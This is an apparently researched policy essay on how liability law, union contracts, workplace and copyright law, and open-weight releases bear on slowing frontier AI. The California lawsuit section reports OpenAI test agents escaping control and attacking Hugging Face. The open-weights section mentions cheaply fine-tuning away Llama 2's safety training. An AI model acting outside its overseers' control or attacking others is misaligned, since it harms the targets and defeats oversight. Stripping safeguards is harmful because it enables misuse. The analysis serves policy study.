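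Insurance would help somewhat. Weil wants developers to carry more of it as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. If the law required this developer to buy $300 billion of coverage, an insurer would have to charge at least $300 million a year to break even. The developer's expected cost would rise to $500 million, and the insurer would have a strong reason to inspect its security before setting a price. Cutting the risk in half would then save the developer $250 million a year, which is still less than the better security would cost. Full coverage of $2 trillion would make the savings large enough, but that is more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers.

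In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to be insured or feasibly compensated. He therefore proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that shows the same kind of danger.

In the example without insurance, the developer escapes $1.8 billion of expected cost each year. Suppose the same weak security also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. A court could make the developer bear the missing cost by adding $18 billion in punitive damages to the award for each such accident, since a 10 percent chance of paying $18 billion costs $1.8 billion on average. If the better security cut both risks in half, it would now save the developer about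 $1 billion a year, and the developer would buy it.

An award like that would be very hard to get, because the punitive damages would be 180 times the actual harm. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution. At nine times the harm, the punitive damages in this example would be $900 million, adding only $90 million a year to the developer's expected cost. A new statute might persuade the courts to allow more, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit.

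The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If the yearly probability were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $1.8 billion. AI experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten, and each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case.

Another weakness, which Weil conceded in an online discussion, is that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning shots "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk." A developer in this example might spend $50 million a year to stop all the small accidents. It would save more than $1.8 billion, but the disaster would be just as likely. Weil proposes awarding these damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That is sensible in principle, but it would give courts another difficult technical question.

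Companies could also hide small accidents, so liability for near misses would probably work only if frontier safety rules required developers to report incidents. This gives advocates a reason to want both kinds of law.

### California sues OpenAI

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a good example of a small accident that signals the risk of larger ones. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Ordinary damages for the attack would be small.

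California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

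Bonta is suing under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, which could make the total far larger. Even so, an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

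In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the attack. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, claiming that it had given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. State lawyers are therefore pursuing the same company over both present harms and loss of control, without having to decide which is more important.

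### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

A few days earlier, on November 12, four nonprofits had gone further. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

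They rely on the same law against unfair business practices. Private parties can sue under it only if they have lost money or property, which is presumably why the nonprofits say that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. That is a fairly weak basis for halting an industry, and a judge would probably hesitate to do so. But the complaint makes good use of the companies' own warnings, since executives' public statements that AI might destroy humanity are some evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

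The plaintiffs are a small coalition of Public Citizen, which campaigns for consumers, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. No union or creators' organization joined them. A freeze would have divided the unions, and creators' own suits against AI companies are about copyright.

### Could one law serve all three groups?

The AI LEAD Act would be a reasonable starting point. To satisfy catastrophic-risk advocates, Congress would have to extend it to unreleased models, make insurance compulsory, and probably add some version of Weil's punitive damages. Even with these changes, the law would deter accidents and limited disasters but do much less to prevent extinction, so it would not replace the ban on superintelligence that some people want.

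The AI LEAD Act would help creators more than its list of endorsers suggests. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury," so an actor who lost work because of a cloned voice might be able to sue the developer of a general-purpose model if she could show that a reasonable filter would have prevented the cloning. The NO FAKES Act wouldn't block her suit, because its protection for such developers applies only to claims under that act. But under the AI LEAD Act she would have to prove a defect and a loss, while the NO FAKES Act would let her object just because nobody had asked her permission. Actors would therefore want both laws, and writers would still want Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

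Unions would gain the least as representatives of workers. A worker who lost her job because of a faulty performance-scoring system might have a claim against its developer, but the judge would usually have to drop her employer, the company her union bargains with, from the case. The act doesn't list unions among those who may sue, so a union would have to help members bring their own cases. The act would do nothing for people who lose their jobs to AI that works. The teachers' federation is a partial exception, because it has campaigned on chatbots that harm children, the kind of harm the bill's sponsors had in mind.

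A combined law is possible, but the bill would contain several different claims, and AI companies could accept the cheaper ones and fight the rest.

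## Whether union contracts, workplace laws and copyright claims slow frontier AI

Unions and creators can already use contracts, state labor laws and copyright suits to make AI more expensive, without waiting for a new liability law. Catastrophic-risk advocates who want to slow the AI race might hope that these tools will do so.

Whether union contracts, workplace laws and copyright claims slow frontier AI depends on which stage they delay. A developer might take longer to train its next model, which is what advocates of a pause mainly want. It might train the model on schedule but release it later or with some abilities switched off. Or employers might take longer to start using the finished model. Slower adoption gives workers time to adjust, but a dangerous model would still exist. A later release wouldn't help much either if the model could do damage from inside the company.

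### What writers and actors won

The screenwriters' 2023 contract protects their pay and credit from AI. AI output doesn't count as literary material under the contract, so a studio can't use it to cut a writer's fee or share of the credit. A studio also can't make a writer use AI, and it must tell writers when it gives them material that AI produced. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

In 2023, after a 118-day strike, SAG-AFTRA won consent and pay terms for the use of actors' digital replicas. A studio that uses a replica to create new scenes in a film the actor is already working on generally owes the actor for the days the scenes would have taken in person. This rule removes much of the saving, so it probably discourages some uses of AI, but only on film sets.

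Both unions signed new contracts in 2026. The writers approved theirs by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). It keeps the 2023 terms and adds that a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any pay for writers. It can't veto the license and has little leverage to block it, because studios normally own the scripts they commission.

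AI wasn't the writers' main concern that year. The WGA's contract summary calls the health fund a key focus and projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to it, but covers the new AI terms in one paragraph.

The actors focused on "synthetic performers" such as Tilly Norwood, which AI generates without copying any particular actor. The studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly," and a producer who wants a synthetic performer must show that it would bring "significant additional value." TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that the contract doesn't define this phrase. The union expects the wording, backed by arbitration, to limit synthetic performers to a handful of edge cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Only 19.3 percent of eligible members voted, so the 91 percent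 approval is weak evidence of how most actors feel.

These contracts run for four years instead of the usual three, and the writers' contract lasts until 2030. An arbitrator may therefore have to apply a phrase from 2026 to AI that the negotiators had never seen.

Unions outside Hollywood have also won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* notes. But only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so contracts alone can't do much to slow adoption across the economy.

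### California's replica and workplace laws

State laws also cover people without a union contract. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that restrict how studios use digital replicas of a performer's voice or face. AB 2602 covers performers' contracts, and AB 1836 covers dead performers. Under AB 1836, anyone who puts an unauthorized replica in a film or recording can owe the estate at least $10,000. AI developers can comply with both laws without changing how they train models.

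Newsom signed a larger set of workplace bills on September 30, 2026. The best known is the No Robo Bosses Act, an earlier version of which he vetoed in 2025. He signed the new version on the last possible day, over the objections of the state's Chamber of Commerce, which complained of "overly broad definitions," according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored or co-sponsored four of the five bills below, and the nurses' union sponsored AB 1979.

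| Bill | New rule | What an employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 (No Robo Bosses Act) | No firing or disciplining workers on an AI system's judgment alone | Let software recommend it, if a person reviews the case and other evidence supports it |
| SB 951 | Workers get more information about layoffs that AI causes | Lay them off |
| AB 1331 | No AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Monitor people at their desks |
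| AB 1883 | No AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their brains | Measure how much they produce |
| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals make the decisions in patient care | Give those professionals AI tools |

An employer could obey all these laws and still buy as much AI as before. SB 951 might affect politics more than AI purchases, because it should produce official evidence of how many layoffs AI causes, though employers will have an obvious reason to attribute layoffs to other causes.

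Three bills Newsom had signed earlier that month protect jobs more directly. They bar AI from replacing faculty at California State University, require public school employees and contractors to be human, and require businesses to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request. The customer service law may well save jobs, since a company that has replaced its whole call center would have to hire some people back.

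Even these laws leave developers a large market. California State University's professors now have legal protection from being replaced by AI, but the university is still an OpenAI customer. In 2025, it agreed to provide ChatGPT to about half a million students and staff.

Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO welcomed the September 30 laws but said there was "still a long way to go" before workers had a say in how companies develop AI. Catastrophic-risk advocates got more from another bill Newsom signed that day. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the bill requires companies that make synthetic DNA to verify their customers and check what they send out. That could stop someone from using an AI model's instructions to make a pathogen, but it doesn't slow the model's development.

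### From fewer sales to less training

Workplace rules could still slow training indirectly. If the rules lead employers to buy less AI, developers earn less, and investors have less reason to fund them. With less money, developers train smaller models or train them later. Each step is plausible, but the effect shrinks with each one.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, 40 percent of it from American employers. California has about 14 percent of the American economy. If its laws cut employers' AI purchases by a tenth, the developer would lose $280 million, or 0.56 percent of its revenue. If its training budget, which normally triples every year, fell by the same proportion, the developer could afford a training run of any given size about two days later than otherwise.

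The delay would be about two weeks if all 50 states passed laws with the same effect, and about two and a half months if American employers cut their purchases in half.

That calculation may understate the effect, because investors pay for profits they expect years from now. A few strict laws might convince them that governments will never let AI replace workers on the scale they had counted on, and investment could then fall much further than revenue, as Leicht expects it would after a pause. But the laws California has passed so far are mild enough that they could instead increase AI sales, because an employer worried about lawsuits may be more willing to buy AI once it knows what the law requires.

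Lower sales may also fail to slow AI development. If sales fall, a developer can use the spare computing power for its own research, as Leicht has warned. It might even train a better model on a smaller budget if AI makes the research cheaper. Laws that slow adoption at work therefore affect training most when developers depend on customers, and developers may become less dependent on customers as their models improve.

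Slower adoption could still help people keep the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. This is a reason to support workplace laws, separate from whether they slow frontier AI.

### A bill to reveal what models learned from

Copyright applies more directly to training, because a developer has to copy a book or picture to train a model on it. Creators' main obstacle is often that they don't know whether a developer copied their work. California's 2024 disclosure law, AB 2013, requires only a general summary of the training data, so an illustrator who suspects a developer used her work may have to sue to find out.

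AB 412 would have made this easier by letting her send a developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its records and tell her which ones it had used. Each day of delay after that would have been a separate violation, worth at least $1,000. A developer that ignored 1,000 copyright owners for 100 days past the deadline could have owed them $100 million. However, a late amendment would have given developers another 30 days to comply before anyone could sue.

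SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association sponsored AB 412, and California's labor federation supported it. None of them presented it as a way to slow AI. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told senators that it did "not say whether or how models can be trained" and didn't require anyone to pay. Tim Friedlander, president of the voice actors' association, said his many meetings in Washington had "not been about regulating AI" but about creators' rights to protect their work, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Friedlander also co-founded a creators' coalition on AI with Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

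The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that complying with the bill was practically impossible and that it would protect the biggest AI companies from competition (Masnick and Mullin, *ab 412*). The founder of a three-person music app told senators that he couldn't afford to comply. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, replied that storage companies already sell software that finds near-identical files.

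If the foundation was right about the costs, AB 412 would have burdened small companies most and done little to slow frontier developers, who could have hired the lawyers and engineers they needed.

The Assembly had passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. The Senate's appropriations committee then held it on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and the session ended without a full Senate vote on it.

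### What the courts have decided

The most important copyright question is whether AI training counts as "fair use," an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier made something substantially new and whether the copying hurts the market for the original. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled directly on AI training.

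In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use because the model was so different from the books. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites. He did allow what Anthropic began doing in 2024, which was to buy printed books, many of them used, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Authors earn nothing from the sale of used copies, so a developer can follow the ruling without paying them.

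Meta also won a case brought by authors that year, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but Judge Vince Chhabria said they lost partly because they had brought too little evidence. He thought authors would often win if they showed that AI could flood the market with competing books.

The third case involved a much simpler system, a search tool that the start-up Ross Intelligence built using summaries from Thomson Reuters' rival legal database. Thomson Reuters won, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

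Writing for a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens companies such as OpenAI. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Other courts are hearing more than 100 copyright cases about AI, by an industry lobbyist's count, and the fair use question was unsettled in early November (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

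The emphasis on markets makes copyright less likely to restrain the most dangerous AI. A novelist has her strongest case against a model that writes novels. A model that designs pathogens or finds security holes doesn't take readers from her, and one that a developer uses only for its own research may never compete with her. Chhabria also suggested that training on copyrighted books for nonprofit purposes such as national security might be fair use despite some harm to the market.

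### The price of half a million books

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims in *Bartz*, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, rejecting arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them (AP (2026)). Anthropic had downloaded far more files, so the settlement comes to about $214 per pirated copy.

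Anthropic could easily raise the money. In September 2025, the month Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement, the company announced $13 billion of new investment at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was less than an eighth of that investment and less than 1 percent of the company's value. In February 2026, Anthropic announced another $30 billion. The settlement required it to destroy its pirated files but not Claude, and it continued to train new models.

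The authors could have threatened Anthropic with much larger damages. American law allows up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books. A jury was never likely to award that much, but a fraction of it could have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025. The authors instead accepted about 2 percent of the maximum. That was sensible because a bankrupt company can't pay anybody, and for the same reason creators are unlikely to use a lawsuit to shut a developer down.

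### Does payment stop training or only price it?

If creators always settle, copyright makes training more expensive but doesn't limit it. Developers have also been buying licenses without waiting for a verdict. In 2024, News Corp licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in a deal that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a book that year for a three-year AI license. Record companies sued the AI music services Suno and Udio, but by the end of 2025 some of the record companies had settled and become business partners of the services they had sued.

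A high enough price for text would stop training. The committee's analysis of AB 412 cites a report that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion words. If an average book has 100,000 words, the books in the Anthropic settlement contain about 48 billion words, and Anthropic paid roughly three cents a word. At that rate, GPT-4's training text would have cost more than $300 billion, compared with the $63 million the analysis gives for computing.

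No developer would pay that, but most text on the internet would sell for far less than a published book, and much of it has no registered copyright. And the settlement was compensation for piracy, which costs more than a license. Developers could also use more text from the public domain or text their own models write. Copyright claims would probably cost developers a lot of money and force some redesign, and the richest companies would cope best.

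A court could stop a model outright only by ordering its destruction or banning its use. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it sought the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. American judges rarely choose such a drastic remedy if money would be enough, and they have to consider the public interest, which would include everyone who uses ChatGPT. Even after such an order, the developer could train a replacement on licensed data. That could delay the developer by several months and cost it a lot of money, a bigger setback than any workplace law is likely to cause.

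To use copyright in this way, catastrophic-risk advocates would need plaintiffs who refused to settle. They don't seem to have made such suits central to their strategy, and the suit that four nonprofits filed in November 2026 to freeze new models relies on a different law. Creators mostly want to be asked and paid. The Concept Art Association supported AB 412 partly because it believed disclosure would let artists and developers make a deal. Ben Zhao's Nightshade software alters images so that models learn the wrong things from them, but even this is meant to make unlicensed training so expensive that companies buy licenses instead.

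Copyright can affect a model's release more quickly than its training. When OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 in 2025, it let rights holders keep their characters out of the videos. That limited what users could make with the model, but OpenAI had already trained and released it.

### Unions inside the laboratories

Staff at AI labs could slow training directly by refusing to do it. Some people who worry about AI risk have proposed a union of researchers and engineers from several companies. These workers are hard to replace, and if they all stopped work at once, no company would fall behind its rivals by agreeing to slow down. A union could also protect members who reported dangers.

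The proposal depends on staff being more cautious than their managers, which is far from certain. Many took the job because they wanted to build advanced AI, and many own shares in the company. The most worried employees may leave for a laboratory they consider safer, which would make the remaining staff less worried on average. A company that feared a slowdown could also avoid hiring people who seemed likely to support one.

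Supporters correctly reply that unions have long stopped work over safety and have rarely demanded that it go faster. But unions have mostly acted over dangers to their own members. Miners, for example, have struck over unsafe mines much more often than over the harm burning coal does to other people.

The biggest collective action at a frontier laboratory so far went against caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. The staff had no union, yet he returned within five days, so they clearly had the power that the proposal relies on. But they used it against a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its investors. Many of them were about to sell shares at a high price, and Altman's firing had put that sale in doubt.

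Formal organizing has been much smaller and mostly about other issues. The Alphabet Workers Union has recruited at Google's parent company since 2021 but can't bargain for the whole workforce. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They were angry about Google's defense contracts and its decision to drop a promise not to develop AI for weapons. They hadn't asked Google to develop AI more slowly, but people who organize over military use might later organize over other dangers.

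Labor law would make it harder for AI researchers to strike for slower development. An American union can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and working conditions, but usually not over what the company makes. In Britain, a strike is legally protected only if it is mainly about matters such as employment terms and working conditions. Researchers who struck for a slower training schedule could therefore lose their legal protection, though they could still threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did.

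Staff at AI laboratories may not have long to organize. The laboratories are giving more of their research to AI, which may be reducing the staff's leverage in the way Mohseni's model describes. If a laboratory union took until 2030 to win recognition, a strike might no longer delay the next model by much.

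## Open-weight models

Strikes, contracts and lawsuits work by putting pressure on a company. They are much less effective once a developer has published an open-weight model, because thousands of people may then be running copies that the developer can't change or switch off.

Open weights could divide catastrophic-risk advocates from creators, because many advocates want developers to keep the most capable models under their own control, while some artists depend on free models that they can run at home. But the main creators' organizations have said very little about open weights, and most frontier safety rules don't cover models anywhere near as cheap as the ones artists run at home. Creators have a more serious dispute with the defenders of open models over who should pay for training data.

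### The safety objection

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, close a user's account, and repair the model when somebody finds a way around its safeguards. It gives up all of this when it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. In 2023 a team including Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 this way for less than $200. If a published model is later found to help people make biological weapons, the developer can stop offering downloads but can't recall existing copies. Geoffrey Hinton has compared publishing the weights of the biggest models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the American electronics chain.

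How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A weak model may tell a criminal little that isn't already in a library. Open models have also usually trailed the best closed ones, so governments may get some warning before people can download a model with a dangerous ability. Safety researchers also use open models, because they can study the inner workings without a company's permission. The objection is therefore strongest for a few very capable models and much weaker for the image and voice models that worry creators most.

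### What creators' organizations have asked for

No union has a known position on whether developers should publish model weights, and neither do the creators' organizations most active on AI. These groups mostly ask for consent, payment and disclosure, from developers of open and closed models alike.

The Human Artistry Campaign wants developers to license the work they train on and keep records of it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA has welcomed calls for transparency about training data. In March 2026, the union agreed with the White House that courts should settle disputes over training on copyrighted works, according to TheWrap. British groups representing more than 100,000 artists, illustrators and photographers asked for fair licenses, payment for past use and disclosure of training datasets, according to The Art Newspaper (2025).

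In January 2023, Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who has campaigned with the Concept Art Association, and two other artists sued Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney, which keeps its model private. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, left Stability AI later that year because the company claimed it could train on copyrighted work without permission. He then founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies models whose developers got consent for their training data.

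Spawning, a company co-founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, comes closest to taking a side on open-weight models. It built a search tool that let artists check whether their pictures were in LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion. In 2024 it released a free dataset of about 12 million public-domain images so that people could train image models without taking anyone's work. Since Spawning gives away training data, it presumably doesn't object to open models as such.

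Creators and catastrophic-risk advocates could therefore disagree about which models are acceptable, though they have not yet done so. Fairly Trained could in principle certify an open-weight model that helps people design pathogens, provided its developer had licensed the training data. A catastrophic-risk advocate might accept a closed, well-tested model trained on pirated novels. A joint campaign would have to ask for both licensed data and controlled release. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is only weak evidence that creators would want controlled release, since the union's general counsel praised the bill for exempting cheaper models.

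### What artists gain and lose

Open image and voice models make imitation very hard to stop. RVC, a free voice-conversion program, can learn to copy a voice from about ten minutes of recorded speech. It runs on the user's computer, so no company sees the request or can refuse it. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

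Open weights would also undermine the kind of deal SAG-AFTRA has made with voice-AI companies. An actor who licenses her voice for 10 years needs someone to be able to disable the replica when the license expires, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. Advocates concerned about catastrophic risk raise the same problem on a much larger scale when they object that open-weight models can't be recalled.

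Other artists want open models to stay freely available. In 2023 Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes free copyright licenses, published a letter to Congress from artists who use generative AI. They argued that these tools open up a career that had mostly been for people with money, able bodies and the right connections. One, Tim Simpson, asked Congress to keep open-source tools from being "walled off into monopolized corporate silos." These artists don't speak for a union, but they have a real stake in open models, because someone with her own copy can alter it, pays no subscription, and won't lose a project when a company changes its filters.

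Ben Brooks of Stability AI told Schumer's Senate forums that open models "promote transparency in AI." His company had an interest in saying so, and the claim is only partly true. Weights are numbers, and publishing them doesn't reveal which pictures or books a developer used for training. Artists could search LAION-5B because a German nonprofit had published the dataset separately, but many developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data.

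Open weights also let outsiders check how much of a book a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues measured how likely Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was to continue passages from books word for word. The model had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. Outsiders can't easily run this test on a closed model, because it needs probabilities that the company may not reveal. Such evidence would be very useful to an author suing a developer. Ben Zhao's team also used open image models to test Nightshade, one of creators' best-known defenses against AI, so the tool depended on access to the kind of model it was meant to disrupt.

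### Who can afford a license

The Electronic Frontier Foundation said AB 412 would protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and it makes a similar argument against requiring licenses for training. At the price HarperCollins offered its authors in 2024, $2,500 per book for three years, licensing 100,000 recent books would cost $250 million. That is less than 1 percent of the $30 billion Anthropic announced in February 2026, but far more than most university laboratories or volunteer groups could afford. A licensing requirement might therefore force poorer developers, including many who publish open models, to stop training, while the richest companies could continue.

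An open-weight developer also has less income to pay license fees. A company that sells access to its model can add them to the price, but a developer that gives its weights away can't charge for each use, because it doesn't know when anybody uses the model. The annual payments that the Authors Guild proposes would also be hard to apply to an open-weight model, because nobody could tell when people had stopped using it and there might never be any revenue to share.

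Creators can fairly reply that Meta and Alibaba, which have published some of the best-known open models, can afford to buy books. Poorer developers can train on Spawning's dataset of public-domain pictures, although these tend to be old. Legislators could also set fees as a share of revenue, so that a volunteer project would owe nothing. That would create a loophole, because a rich company could fund a nonprofit to train a free model and then build a product on it. Something similar has already happened with data, when Stability AI, a commercial company, trained its models on a collection that a nonprofit had assembled.

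Catastrophic-risk advocates could take either side in this dispute. Regulators could more easily inspect a few rich developers than hundreds of small ones. But people who fear gradual disempowerment have reason to dislike a market that only a few companies can afford to enter.

### How three laws treat open weights

California's SB 1047 did not exempt open-weight models, but its final text included some allowances for them. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those on other people's computers. The board overseeing the rules would have included a member of the open-source community.

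SB 1047 would have allowed companies to publish very expensive models, but open developers would have faced the difficulty of taking reasonable care to prevent altered copies, as well as the original, from causing critical harm. Someone who altered a model would have become its legal developer only after spending more than $10 million and using a very large amount of computing power on further training. Removing the safeguards for $200 would have fallen far below that threshold, so the original developer would have kept its duties.

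The NO FAKES Act doesn't mention open models. The text a U.S. Senate committee approved in June 2026 applies the same test to toolmakers whether they offer a free download or a paid service. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz cited free speech in blocking an attempt to pass the bill without a formal vote, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had voted for the bill in committee that summer.

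Defenders of open models dislike the bill's rules on tools. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) relayed the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to an earlier version, which also made toolmakers liable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open-source projects and small companies will suffer most. It imagines a program that animates old photographs being shut down by anyone who appears in one. That example seems mistaken, because the bill covers tools for copying "a specifically identified individual," and a general photo program isn't designed to copy anyone in particular. Cato's point about legal costs is better, since a volunteer who receives a legal notice may take down a lawful tool because he can't afford a lawyer.

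The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three in force, and it has special rules for open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a genuinely free license doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data, which are the parts creators care about most, though European creators' groups have complained that the summary is too vague. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, so the most capable open models have the same safety duties as closed ones. Creators and catastrophic-risk advocates could probably both support a stricter version of this arrangement.

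### One cloned voice

Suppose a fan downloads an open voice model that cost $2 million to train. He trains it further on an actor's audiobooks and uploads the result to a model-sharing site under her name. A stranger then uses it to post 20 fake recordings of her recommending a diet pill.

| | SB 1047 | NO FAKES Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Not covered | Not liable for a general voice tool | Probably few duties, since the model only produces speech |
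| Fan who altered the model | Not covered | $5,000 for the tool, or more if her losses and his profits are higher | May have to make the output detectable as AI |
| Model-sharing site | Not covered | Usually liable only if it ignores a valid notice | No specific duty |
| Stranger who posted the recordings | Not covered | $5,000 a recording, or more if her losses and his profits are higher | Must disclose that they are fake, unless the use is purely personal |
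| What the actor can claim | Nothing | Money, legal fees and a court order | No damages under the act itself |

SB 1047 wouldn't have helped the actor even if the model had cost $1 billion. A cloned voice falls far short of the bill's definition of "critical harm," and she couldn't have sued under it anyway.

Under the NO FAKES Act, the fan would owe her at least $5,000 and the stranger at least $100,000, but she would have to find them to collect. She could subpoena the site for its information on the uploader, but it might have only a disposable email address. The site would probably remove the altered model once she sent a valid notice. Some sites that host users' uploads would also have to remove matching copies of a fake recording, but not copies of the tool that made it. If other users uploaded the altered model to 40 more pages, she would have to find and report each one.

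The AI Act's marking rule covers open-source speech generators too, but a user who controls the software can often remove the marking. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine would not go to the actor, who would have to seek damages under national law.

To hold the original developer liable, she would need a law like the AI LEAD Act, which tests whether a safer design was available. A filter might not qualify as one, since the fan could have removed it. She might have to argue that the only safer design was to keep the weights private. If a court agreed, its ruling could restrict open models more than any of the three laws does. Catastrophic-risk advocates might welcome that, but artists such as Simpson could lose the tools they work with.

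### Chinese models in American products

American companies are also adopting open-weight models from developers that American creators and legislators have little power over. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, The Record).

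Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system.

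Unions are trying to protect the work of answering customers and summarizing their calls. Employers could keep automating that work with models they have already downloaded, even if every American developer stopped training tomorrow. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a royalty on sales would raise no money for creators from these companies' use of the models.

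Catastrophic-risk advocates can't solve their problem with an American law alone either. If only American developers had to keep their weights private, American companies could download more models from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Its proposed remedies apply mostly to American buyers, and include barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and requiring an "AI bill of materials," a list of the components in an AI product. If that list named the underlying model, it might also help an actor find out which model a commercial voice service had used to copy her voice.

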